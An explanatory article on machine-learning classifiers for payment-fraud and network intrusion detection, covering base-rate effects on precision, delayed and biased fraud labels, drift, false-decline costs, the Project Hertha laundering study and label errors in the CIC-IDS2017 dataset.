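# Machine learning for fraud detection and intrusion detection: risks and assurance of critical classifiers

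## What fraud and intrusion classifiers do, and why they count as critical

Banks and payment companies use machine learning to estimate the chance that each payment is fraudulent. Security teams use it in intrusion detection systems, software that picks out malicious traffic and files. Both usually use a tabular classifier, a model that takes one row of named features and assigns it to a class, such as fraud or legitimate. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 33% used AI for fraud detection and 37% for cybersecurity. Another 31% expected to start using it for fraud detection within three years.

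### From a payment to a decision

When a customer buys €240 headphones from an online shop late at night, on a phone the bank has not seen before, the bank's software puts together a row of features before the bank responds to the shop. The amount, merchant, time, country and device come with the payment. Other features come from the bank's records, such as the number of payments the card made in the last hour and how €240 compares with the customer's average over the past three months. This history matters because a €240 payment is ordinary for some customers and very unusual for others.

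The model turns the row into a score, say between 0 and 1, and the bank sets thresholds for acting on it. It might approve everything under 0.6, decline everything over 0.9 and send the rest to review, where an analyst looks at the payment or the customer has to confirm it in an app. If the headphones score 0.7, the customer gets a prompt on the phone. If the bank lowers the 0.6 threshold to 0.4, it catches more fraud but also bothers more honest customers. The bank chooses the thresholds as a business decision, and the model does not learn them from data.

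The model that produces the score is often a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree routes a row through a series of yes-or-no tests (is the amount over €200? is the device new?) until the row reaches a leaf that holds a number. Gradient boosting builds many small trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers to get the score.

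Trees are still used here, although neural networks took over images and text years ago. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) lists four reasons from an earlier survey of the field: tabular training data is often of low quality, its features depend on one another in irregular ways, neural networks are sensitive to how engineers prepare the data, and some features matter far more than others. A tree handles most of these problems fairly well because it can split on the one column that matters and ignore the rest.

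The gap in performance has narrowed. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes five neural designs as on par with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree library, on its tasks. But a bank has little reason to switch to a model that is only as good as one that already works and takes little compute to train. Gradient boosting made up 32% of all the AI uses, not only fraud, that firms reported to the Bank of England and FCA, compared with 10% for transformers, the design behind large language models. For fraud, *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) still describes boosted trees as a common production choice.

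### From a flow to an alert

A network intrusion detector often works from flows, which are summary records of individual network conversations. For example, when an office laptop opens an encrypted connection to a server abroad, the router exports a record with the two addresses, the two ports, the protocol, the duration, and the packet and byte counts. The record leaves out what the laptop sent, which encryption would hide from the detector anyway. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, say detectors have come to rely on flow records instead of packet contents because of encryption, privacy rules and the volume of traffic.

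The remaining steps resemble those in the payment case. A classifier scores the row, and a score over the threshold raises an alert, which joins an analyst's queue or triggers an automatic block. Older detectors match activity against signatures, which are patterns of known attacks. This is fast and precise for those attacks, but the main argument for learned detectors is that they can also catch attacks that have no signature yet.

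A single flow is often weak evidence. A forty-second flow that sends three kilobytes to an unfamiliar server could be a software update check or malware reporting to its operator, and an analyst could perhaps tell which only by seeing it repeat every ten minutes. El Mahdaouy and colleagues stress that the traces of a real attack spread over many flows and several machines, and over minutes to days, while most research still classifies flows one at a time.

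### Why accuracy misleads

Take a million card payments of which 0.17% are fraudulent. That is the rate in a public dataset of 284,807 card payments that Zeng and colleagues use. It gives 1,700 frauds and 998,300 legitimate payments. Now suppose that a model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments. It catches 1,530 frauds, misses 170 and raises about 9,983 false alerts. The usual measures are then:

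- Recall, the share of real frauds that the model catches: 1,530 of 1,700, or 90%.
- False-positive rate, the share of legitimate payments that it wrongly flags: 9,983 of 998,300, or 1%.
- Precision, the share of alerts that are right: 1,530 of 11,513, or about 13%.

Accuracy is the share of all payments that the model classifies correctly, here 98.98%. A program that approved every payment would catch no fraud but have a higher accuracy, 99.83%, so people who work on fraud mostly disregard accuracy.

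Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. To compare models without choosing a single threshold, researchers vary it from strict to lax, plot precision against recall at each setting and measure the area under the curve, called PR-AUC. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that ranks payments at random gets roughly the share of fraud in the data, here 0.0017. PR-AUC is a good summary of how well a model ranks rare cases, but it averages over thresholds that no bank would use. It also changes with the share of fraud, so values from different datasets are hard to compare.

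A precision of 13% may be workable. It means about 7.5 alerts for every fraud caught. In the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the EU's banking regulator and its central bank, the average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was worth €76. On that figure, review pays for itself only if it costs less than about €10 per alert. This rough estimate ignores the further frauds prevented by blocking a stolen card and the annoyance to about 6.5 honest customers for each fraud caught. A prompt in an app costs well under €10, but an analyst's time may cost more.

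### The base-rate problem

The share of all cases that are really fraud or attacks is the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When fraud is rare, 1 − *b* is practically 1, and precision depends on how *f* compares with *b* × *r*. Half of the alerts are right when the two are about equal, which in the example requires a false-positive rate of 0.15% rather than 1%. Better recall hardly helps, since catching every fraud would only raise precision from 13.3% to 14.6%. Cutting false positives tenfold while keeping recall at 90% would raise it to about 61%.

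The same model can therefore look very different depending on where it is measured. The table gives figures per million payments, holds recall at 90% and the false-positive rate at 1%, and varies only the base rate.

| Payments | Base rate | Frauds caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments | 3.5% | 31,500 | 9,650 | 77% |
| The public card dataset above | 0.17% | 1,530 | 9,983 | 13% |
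| Remote card payments in Europe, 2024 | 0.068% | 612 | 9,993 | 6% |
| All card payments in Europe, 2024 | 0.015% | 135 | 9,999 | 1% |

The European rates come from the EBA and ECB, which counted 17.06 million frauds among 111.05 billion card payments. They counted only frauds that went through. A bank's model also receives the attempts that the bank blocks, so the base rate at its input is higher than these figures. Even so, a team that tunes a model on a dataset with 3.5% fraud and deploys it on ordinary card traffic should expect a larger share of its alerts to be false than in testing.

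The problem is worse for network traffic. If 100 of 10 million flows are malicious, a detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 99 of them and raises about 10,000 false alerts, so its precision is about 1%. In the botnet dataset in *Tabular Bench*, 0.7% of rows are malicious, 700 times the share in this example, and the same detector would have a precision of 87%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates how base rates affect intrusion detection on a small office network with a couple of dozen users. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions a day that each touch ten records, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. At that base rate, even a detector that never misses an intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the false-alarm rate is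 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, not the ability to recognise attacks, limits what an intrusion detector can do.

How much this matters depends on how people respond when most alarms are false. Axelsson had no security experiments on this question, so he used studies of operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. He took them to indicate that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. An attacker can exploit this distrust, and Axelsson cites advice from 1948 to get past an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

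He acknowledged that his inputs were guesses, and the detectors he compared against his requirement are no longer in use. Several missed the requirement by a factor of ten to a thousand, although the best came close. The arithmetic still holds, and El Mahdaouy and colleagues write that the effect persists in detectors built on deep learning.

The calculation leaves out some things, most of which would favour the detector. It counts flows, while analysts care about intrusions. A single break-in may produce a hundred malicious flows, and catching three of them could be enough. Software can also merge related alerts into one case, or pass them to a second check. If a second check let through 1% of the 10,000 false alerts and 95% of the true ones, precision would rise from 1% to nearly 50%. But that requires the two checks to make unrelated mistakes, and both will often flag the same unusual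 but harmless connection.

### What "critical" can mean

"Critical" can mean several different things when applied to fraud and intrusion classifiers, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. The word is not a legal label for these systems, and the EU's AI Act does not class them as high-risk.

These classifiers are critical partly because a lot of money depends on them. Zeng and colleagues cite global card-fraud losses of $33.41 billion in 2024. The figure comes from a card-industry trade publication, the Nilson Report, whose *Issue 1298* (2025) gives it as a 1.2% fall from $33.83 billion the year before. The full data is behind a paywall, so outsiders cannot easily check it. The publisher's own announcement, *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), compares the losses with $51.92 trillion in card volume, or about 6.4 cents per $100, and lists card issuers,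 merchants and payment processors as bearing them. Cardholders are not on that list, but they lose money too. The EBA and ECB found that payment users in Europe bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in 2024, and around 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers. No equally clear figure exists for missed intrusions. The closest evidence in the UK survey is firms' opinion that cybersecurity is the highest systemic risk.

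These classifiers are also critical in the sense that they must decide quickly. The 111 billion card payments in the European figures come to roughly 3,500 a second, so a model with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 35 false alerts a second, too many for analysts to review. Credit transfers used to leave more time, but instant transfers, which arrive within seconds, grew from just under 10% to nearly 16% of transfers by number over three years. Since October 2025, most payment providers have had to be able to send them within the euro area. It is less clear whether speed itself makes fraud worse. The number of fraudulent instant transfers rose by 175% while the number of instant transfers rose by 98%, but by value, fraud grew more slowly than payments.

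Firms told the Bank of England and FCA that 55% of their AI uses involve some degree of automated decision-making, but only 2% involve fully autonomous decisions. These figures cover all uses of AI, so they don't measure how many payments a model declines without human review.

A classifier may also be critical because many institutions rely on the same supplier, so one mistake can affect them all at once, as in the July 2024 outage that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. In the UK survey, third parties supplied a third of AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier. The three most-cited model providers accounted for 44% of all mentions of providers, up from 18%. This share does not measure how much business depends on them, and again it is not specific to fraud or security, but the trend towards shared suppliers seems clear enough. In addition, 46% of firms said they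 only partly understood the AI they use, largely because of models bought from outside.

Attackers also adapt. European rules require strong customer authentication for many payments, meaning two independent proofs of identity such as a password and a phone. The EBA (2025) judged that it works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that "fraudsters are adapting". They increasingly persuade customers to make the payment themselves instead of stealing their credentials. This manipulation rose from 65% to 74% of credit-transfer fraud by value between 2023 and 2024. The EBA and ECB advise caution about trends from only three years of data, but a rise of that size in one year is hard to dismiss. It makes fraud harder for a classifier to detect, because the real customer is paying from the usual phone and place, and many of the features that used to reveal a thief look normal.

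### Where the comparison with physical safety breaks down

Fraud and intrusion classifiers can reasonably be compared to a reactor's shutdown system or a train's brakes in how operators deal with alarms, and Axelsson relied on this comparison. It is weaker in other respects, because a reactor can be made safe by shutting it down, while a payment network has no safe state. Declining every payment does harm, as does approving every payment. Similarly, an intrusion detector that wrongly cuts off a hospital's traffic may do more damage than the suspected attack.

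Single errors in card fraud are also small and often reversible. A bank can refund €76, and the harm lies in the total. A single missed intrusion, however, can be large and irreversible. The largest difference is that past performance is weaker evidence for these classifiers. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from the record of similar valves, but fraudsters and intruders look for a classifier's weak spots, so last year's miss rate is a much poorer guide to next year's.

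A classifier that worked in testing can later fail because of drift, evasion or poisoning. Drift is change over time in the data, or in the relation between features and labels, that makes a trained model worse. Even a shift in honest customers' shopping habits can cause it. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. A poisoning attack corrupts a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. Axelsson already listed a version of poisoning among the weaknesses of self-learning detectors, in which an intruder trains the system to accept his activity as normal.

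## A card-fraud detector whose labels arrive late

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, but a fraud model can learn only from payments that have been labelled fraudulent or genuine. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes how slowly and unevenly those labels arrive, based on the system that Worldline, a European payment processor, uses every day.

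### Where the labels come from

A payment request must first pass basic checks, such as the PIN, the card's status and the balance, and then blocking rules that investigators write by hand, such as one that denies any internet payment to an unsecured website. The system authorises all payments that pass, and the classifier scores them afterwards. In the headphones example, the bank scored the payment before it answered the shop. The aim here is to find stolen cards and block them before the thief uses them again.

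The classifier gives each authorised payment a probability of fraud, and the riskiest go to investigators, who phone the cardholders and record whether each payment was genuine. When they find a fraud, they block the card and check its other recent payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed in their experiments that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The larger of their two datasets has about 185,000 payments a day.

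The labels from these calls ("feedback" in the paper) arrive the same day. The other labels take much longer. Some customers notice a strange payment on their statement and dispute it, which involves paperwork. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, perhaps a month, the system treats it as genuine. Each night the model retrains on the new feedback and on the older payments whose waiting period has just ended.

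*Credit Card Fraud Detection* mostly assumes a delay of seven days. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay on a real system and found that only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days, so seven days is a fair but slightly optimistic assumption. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud, so the next payment usually comes before the block.

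### Why the labels are biased

Feedback is recent, but it covers only the cards that the model selected for investigators to check. Fraud is far more common among those cards than among ordinary payments, and even the genuine payments tend to look suspicious. A classifier trained only on feedback learns to separate fraud from genuine payments that look suspicious, but its training data contains few ordinary payments. The process is also circular, because a new kind of fraud that gets a low score isn't investigated, and the model can't learn to detect it until customers complain.

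The delayed labels cover nearly everything the system authorised, so they represent ordinary traffic much better, but they describe fraud from last week or last month. They also contain errors, because a fraud that no customer notices enters the training data as a genuine payment. Such errors occur without any attack, although an attacker could also corrupt labels on purpose.

Neither source covers declined payments. Suppose a rule denies a €900 laptop order. No money moves, so there is nothing to dispute. The bank may learn that the order was genuine if the cardholder rings to complain, but it cannot easily tell an honest customer who switches to another card from a thief who gives up. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, a bank cannot simply count its false declines. The fraud that an effective rule stops also disappears from the training data, so a model trained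 on the remaining data may no longer recognise that fraud if the bank drops the rule.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes the delay in labels from the selection of which cases get labelled. If neither depends on the model or the true class, a performance estimate is only out of date. The estimate becomes biased when what the bank observes depends on the model's decision or on the label, and with card payments it depends on both. Drift detectors, which are statistical tests for changes in a model's performance, have the same problem because they use only labelled cases.

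One way to reduce the bias is to get labels for a random sample of cases. For declined payments, a bank would have to approve some that it would normally refuse, and accept the losses. In a milder version, investigators would check some payments because they are informative rather than risky. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that even this would work, because each such check would take the place of a riskier one and they expect investigators to ignore the request. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless added this kind of selection to the same basic design.

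### Two classifiers instead of one

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues propose to keep the two kinds of label apart. They train one classifier, *F*, only on feedback and another, *D*, only on delayed labels, and then average the two probabilities:

*P*(fraud) = *α* × *P_F*(fraud) + (1 − *α*) × *P_D*(fraud)

They set the weight *α* to 0.5. Adjusting it each day according to which classifier had done better brought no improvement. In the main experiment, *F* used 15 days of feedback and *D* used 8 days of older payments. If a single model trained on both, the more than a million other payments would outweigh the feedback from 100 cards a day.

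Both classifiers are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees trained on different samples. Each tree was trained on all the frauds in its training period and an equally large random sample of genuine payments, which would otherwise have far outnumbered the frauds.

The data cover more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, from September 2013 to January 2014 and from August 2014 to May 2015. About 0.2% were fraudulent. The public card dataset with a fraud rate of 0.17% is an anonymised subset of the data from the earlier period. The researchers removed the card number from the features because a model could otherwise learn that a card with one fraud tends to have more. The bank blocks a card after detecting the first fraud, so learning this pattern would only inflate the test results.

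Their main metric is card precision, the share of the *k* = 100 cards checked each day that turn out to be compromised. It counts cards rather than payments because an investigator deals with all of a card's payments in one call. The table also gives AUC for the later period. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen fraudulent payment above a randomly chosen genuine one, so it covers all payments, not only the riskiest.

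| What the model trains on | Card precision, 2013–14 | Card precision, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed labels, separately | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Last week's payments, all correctly labelled (impossible in practice) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Feedback and delayed labels, pooled | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

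In the later period, investigators found about 12 more compromised cards a day with separate training than with pooled training, using the same number of phone calls. Separate training also beat the model that was given every label from the past week, because investigators have to pick the worst cases out of many suspicious ones, and their feedback consists of just such cases. The model with every label was better at ranking all payments, and the feedback-only model was by far the worst. Separate training may therefore help less at a bank that uses its scores to approve or decline every payment.

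Card precision also varied a lot from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.18 in the later period. Every model did well in February 2015, when many cards were compromised, and badly in October 2014, when few were. This is the base-rate effect again, and a team that watches only precision could think a model is failing when the only change is that fewer cards are compromised.

The researchers also tried importance weighting, a standard correction for biased samples that gives more weight to under-represented kinds of case. It made the feedback classifier worse, lowering card precision from 0.32 to 0.26 in the later period. The payments most likely to receive feedback are also the most likely to be fraud, so the correction gives less weight to the most useful examples. The comparison is not quite clean, because the weighted version used a different type of random forest. But the same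 correction worked when the researchers drew labels at random from payments above €500, which suggests that the problem comes from how the model selects its own training data.

### How much fraud data drifts

The table gives a rough price for a week's delay. The model with last week's correct labels and the model with only delayed labels both learn from about a week of complete data, but one set is a week older. Card precision falls from 0.30 to 0.25, or five fewer compromised cards per hundred calls. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also joined payments from non-consecutive months to create ten streams with a sudden change in the middle. Card precision fell by 12.5% across the change for the delayed-only model and by 7.7% for the combined one. (They compared a model that was never retrained as well, but the text has the stale model winning and takes this as proof of drift. Presumably that is a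 slip, as drift should produce the opposite.)

Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, studied drift in applications to open a bank account. Most of them work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. They released six public datasets called Bank Account Fraud, each with a million artificial applications from a generative model trained on a real bank's data. The applications span eight months, and the monthly fraud rate varies between 0.85% and 1.5% and is higher in the later months.

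The researchers added two features to one dataset that help to reveal fraud in the first six months but not in the last two, as happens when fraudsters learn what gives them away. They trained 100 gradient-boosted models on the first six months and tested them on the last two. The models did much worse than on a matching dataset where the features kept working. The best models on the unmodified data were often no longer the best, so a bank that picks its model on a stable test set may pick the wrong one. The researchers chose the size of the shift, so the experiment does not measure how fast real fraud changes.

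More recent measurements differ on how much drift hurts performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fraud detector over four successive time windows. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and its PR-AUC fell by 46%. The fraud rate also fell, from 3.49% to 3.13%, which lowers PR-AUC by itself, but a relative drop of about 10% can hardly explain so large a loss. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher on F1 but still got worse over time. However, the detector was weak from the start. It was an Isolation Forest, which looks for unusual rows without using fraud labels, and boosted trees might hold up better.

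*When to Retrain* (2026) found almost the reverse in the IEEE-CIS dataset of online payments. A standard statistical test detected shifts in 190 of 428 features between the first and second half of the data, but performance did not consistently get worse. With 590,000 payments, such a test also detects shifts too small to matter. A bank that retrained whenever its features shifted would often do so unnecessarily. Monitoring performance directly would be better, but the bank would have to wait for the labels.

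An average over all payments can also hide drift among frauds. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) used simulated card payments to track how much each feature contributed to a model's scores from month to month. Without retraining, these contributions changed nearly five times as much for frauds as for all payments (0.057 against 0.012, where 0 means no change). Monthly retraining increased the change. This need not mean that the model got worse, but an analyst who relies on its explanations would see them change most for frauds. The analyst would also discover this late, because someone has to confirm the frauds first.

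### Purchases by AI agents

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) names new payment methods, such as mobile wallets, and fraudsters' new tactics as causes of drift. Purchases by AI agents could be the next change of this kind. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes this shift as handing parts of shopping to software that acts under delegated authority. Technical standards for it already exist, including the Agentic Commerce Protocol for checkout between a buyer's agent and a seller, and the Agent Payments Protocol for authorisation and accountability. The same paper notes that shopping agents are still limited in recent evaluations.

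If an agent orders the headphones at 3 a.m. from a server in a data centre, after visiting ten shops in a few seconds, the device, place and timing describe the agent, not the customer. A fraud model trained on human shoppers may mistake the order for a bot testing stolen cards. But a criminal who takes over a customer's agent could make payments that carry valid authority. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) therefore argues that checks on identity and credentials are not enough, and that research has paid too little attention to agents' behaviour.

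These arguments are about what could go wrong, and the closest thing to a measurement is *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), from Gordon AI, which develops a guard for agents that spend money. Across 1,647 services in operation, the median price was between half a cent and two cents in each of eight categories. Human review makes no sense at these prices, since even a few seconds of an analyst's time would cost more than the payment. In the same study, seven detectors that were each allowed to flag 10% of actions together sent 47% to review, so a limit on false alarms has to apply to the final decision rather than to each detector.

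Both findings seem plausible, but they come from a vendor with a product to promote. They also concern software that buys tiny services, so they are weak evidence about agents that buy ordinary goods by card. The claim that such agents' purchases already make card-fraud models worse is an inference from how the models work, and published measurements are hard to find.

### What a false alarm costs, and to whom

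A false alert that leads to a phone call takes a few minutes, but a false decline can lose the bank a customer. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) counts one false decline as heavily as 13 missed frauds, because a customer whose card fails may use it less for years afterwards. A model's total penalty is then the number of frauds it misses plus 13 times the number of honest payments it declines.

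Its test data contained 4,064 frauds, so the cost with no model would be 4,064. At a false-positive rate of about 0.17%, the model caught 1,141 frauds and wrongly flagged 190 payments. Despite its 86% precision, its cost was 2,923 + 13 × 190 = 5,393, higher than with no model. A much stricter threshold caught only 230 frauds, with 11 false alarms, and reduced the cost to 3,977, about 2% lower than with no model.

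Under this weighting, declining a payment is worthwhile only if the model is right more than 13 times out of 14, or 93% of the time. This threshold depends heavily on the number 13, which is a judgement about customers' long-term value. A bank whose customers don't much mind a failed payment could reasonably use a lower number.

False alarms also affect some groups of customers more than others. Jesus and colleagues set their models to flag 5% of honest applicants for bank accounts. The best-performing models flagged honest applicants over 50 at more than three times the rate of younger ones. Since about 23% of applicants were over 50, this implies flag rates of roughly 11% for honest older applicants and 3% for the others. A flagged applicant is refused an account, which is more serious than a failed payment.

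Part of the reason may be that applications in the name of someone over 50 were fraudulent twice as often (1.8% against 0.9%). Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people because banks give older people more credit. Many models treated the two groups more equally in a dataset where the fraud rates were the same. But when the researchers made one group's fraud rate about five times the other's, they were surprised to find that the disparity in false alarms hardly changed. The difference in fraud rates therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

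Counting errors also ignores the size of each fraud. If 90 frauds are of €20 and 10 are of €2,000, a model that catches all the small ones and none of the large ones has a recall of 90% but saves only 8% of the money. Banks therefore also measure the value of the fraud they catch, especially for large transfers that they cannot reverse. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) reports that a model at JPMorganChase found more fraudulent wire transfers with the same number of alerts, while the dollar value flagged did not rise. The flat value could mean that the bank held up no more legitimate money, which would be good, or that the additional frauds were small, which would make the result less impressive.

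Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that models trained to avoid missing expensive frauds tend to raise many false alerts, whereas investigators need precise alerts.

### Project Hertha

A bank sees only its own customers' side of a payment, but criminals often move money through several banks. Project Hertha tested whether the operator of a payment system, who sees payments between all the banks, could help detect this. The Bank of England ran the project with the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub, which published the results in 2025 in *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*. The project studied money laundering rather than card fraud, but according to the report, the proceeds of fraud often pass through the same networks.

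No real dataset covers every bank in a country and identifies the criminal accounts, so the team built an artificial one with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year. They added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. About 1% of accounts were illicit. The models were trained on seven of the types over the first nine months, then tested on those seven and three new types in the last three months. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest.

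| Share of illicit accounts found | Bank alone | Payment system alone | Bank using the payment system's scores | Relative gain over bank alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known types | 52% | 48% | 57% | 9% |
| Unseen types | 33% | 31% | 41% | 26% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% | 12% |

The headline gains of 12% and 26% are relative. In absolute terms, the banks found 5 more of every 100 illicit accounts, and 8 more of every 100 for unseen types. On its own, the payment system did worse than the banks because it had only the time, amount, purpose and coded identities of each payment. Its scores helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks. A bank also gained more by feeding these scores into its own model and learning from past cases when to trust them than by simply combining them with its own scores.

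The BIS Innovation Hub calls the improvement "material, but small", which seems right. The comparison is with a simulated bank. Experts designed both the familiar and the "unseen" schemes, whereas real criminals would respond to the new system.

The artificial data also avoided the problem Worldline faces, because the team knew which accounts were illicit. When the team removed the labels and used unsupervised models, the share of illicit accounts that the payment system detected fell from 39% to 6%, and at least 92% of its alerts were false. A real payment system would be somewhere in between, because banks would report some cases late and never discover others. The report cites a Europol estimate that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit funds, so most of the labels such a model needs may not exist.

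## The CIC-IDS2017 dataset and intrusion detectors that fail on other networks

Banks have to wait to learn which transactions were fraudulent. Intrusion detection researchers mostly avoid this wait by staging attacks themselves, so they know from the start which traffic is malicious. CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick, is one of the most widely used datasets made this way. Detectors routinely score close to 100% on it, but researchers who re-examined its raw traffic found errors in a large share of its records.

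### Five days of staged attacks

Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani, who published the dataset in 2018, set up a victim network and a separate attacker network and recorded the traffic over five days. Software agents trained on the behaviour of real users produced the harmless traffic, such as web browsing, email and file transfers. The team used ready-made tools and its own scripts to carry out the attacks, which included password guessing, port scans, botnet traffic, attacks on web applications and denial of service (keeping a server too busy to respond to anyone else).

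The team's program CICFlowMeter then grouped the packets into about 2.8 million flows and computed about 80 features for each, such as its duration, packet counts and the average time between packets. Packets belong to the same flow if they have the same two addresses, two ports and protocol. The program opens a flow at the first packet of a new conversation and closes it when the connection ends or after a timeout of 120 seconds.

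The team labelled the flows in CIC-IDS2017 by address and time. If the attacker's machine exchanged traffic with a victim while the password-guessing tool was running, they labelled the flow as password guessing without checking what it contained.

### Leftover packets that count as attacks

Most web and email traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which each side sends a packet marked FIN when it has nothing more to send. The connection ends only when both sides have sent a FIN. In 2021, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen reported in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* that CICFlowMeter closed a flow at the first FIN.

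Suppose a laptop fetches a page and the server sends its FIN, which makes CICFlowMeter close the flow. The laptop then acknowledges the FIN and sends its own. CICFlowMeter no longer has an open flow for the connection, so it records these two packets as a new flow with the same label as the first. If the connection was labeled an attack, its last two packets are therefore counted as a second attack.

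Engelen and colleagues call these fragments "appendices". They made up 25.9% of the dataset and as much as half of some attack classes, although they contain almost no information about what happened in the connection. CICFlowMeter also ignored the RST packet, which ends a connection immediately. After some timeouts it swapped a flow's source and destination, and because the labels depended on direction, some attacks could then be labelled benign.

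### Attacks in which nothing happened

Labelling by address and time also marked connections as attacks when they carried no attack. A web attack has to send something to the server, but most of the flows labelled as web password guessing or cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) carried no data from the attacker. The real attacks were in a few long connections. In the botnet traffic, the controller rejected two out of three connection attempts by infected machines. When a denial-of-service attack brought down the server, the empty connections that followed were still labelled as attacks.

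Engelen and colleagues gave such flows a new label, "Attempted". Their table lists 447,362 of them, but the benign class had lost exactly that many flows in the previous step, when the researchers repaired the appendices. The attack classes shrank by only 9,103 flows during relabelling, so the larger number is probably an error.

At least one attack also didn't work as intended. DoS Hulk, which supplied about 41% of the original attack flows, was supposed to keep the server's connections open for around two minutes. The version used in the dataset sent requests to close each connection, which made the attack ineffective. Correcting the records can't fix this because the fault is in the captured traffic.

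Together, the corrections rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, 2022) extended the review to the dataset's successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and released improved versions of both. Lanvin and colleagues (2023) found further errors, which Silva, Pinto and colleagues (*Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset*, 2025) summarise as mislabelled port scans and duplicated traffic.

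### What the corrections did to the scores

Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest on the original and the corrected data, counting the Attempted flows as benign. The table shows F1 scores for some classes.

| Class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
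| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average of all classes | – | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average stayed at 0.99 because benign flows and a few huge attack classes dominate it, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have noticed neither the errors nor the correction. Results for the rare classes changed a lot, and recall for botnet traffic rose from 45% to 99%. Some of these results depend on very few flows because the model was tested on a quarter of the data. The test set had about seven cross-site scripting flows and three SQL injection flows, all three of which the model missed.

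Scores rose after the correction mainly because the model no longer has to label empty connections as attacks, which makes the task easier. The change is reasonable for a detector that looks at each flow in isolation, but an analyst would still want to know that a computer keeps trying to reach a botnet's controller. The higher scores do not show that the detector would do better on a real network.

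The duplicates are another reason to distrust high scores. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) removed 384,774 flows, nearly all exact copies, from the 2.1 million usable flows in Liu's improved version. Only 7,695 of the remaining flows were port scans. If a researcher splits the data at random without removing copies, many test flows also appear in the training data, and a model can get them right by memorising them.

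### How a model can score near 100% without learning the attack

In a simplified example, a tool on a test network makes 4,000 connections to guess passwords on port 21, the usual port for an old file-transfer service. Ordinary users connect to that port only 40 times. A model that learns to flag every connection to port 21 catches every attack, and 99% of its alerts are right. At a company whose offices exchange files over port 21 all day, the same model flags every transfer and misses any attacker who guesses passwords on another port.

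Training doesn't correct the foolish rule, because nothing in the training data contradicts it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The original CIC-IDS2017 files made this easy because they included each flow's addresses, ports and timestamp. The attacks came from one set of machines on a fixed timetable, so either the address or the hour could reveal much about a flow's label.

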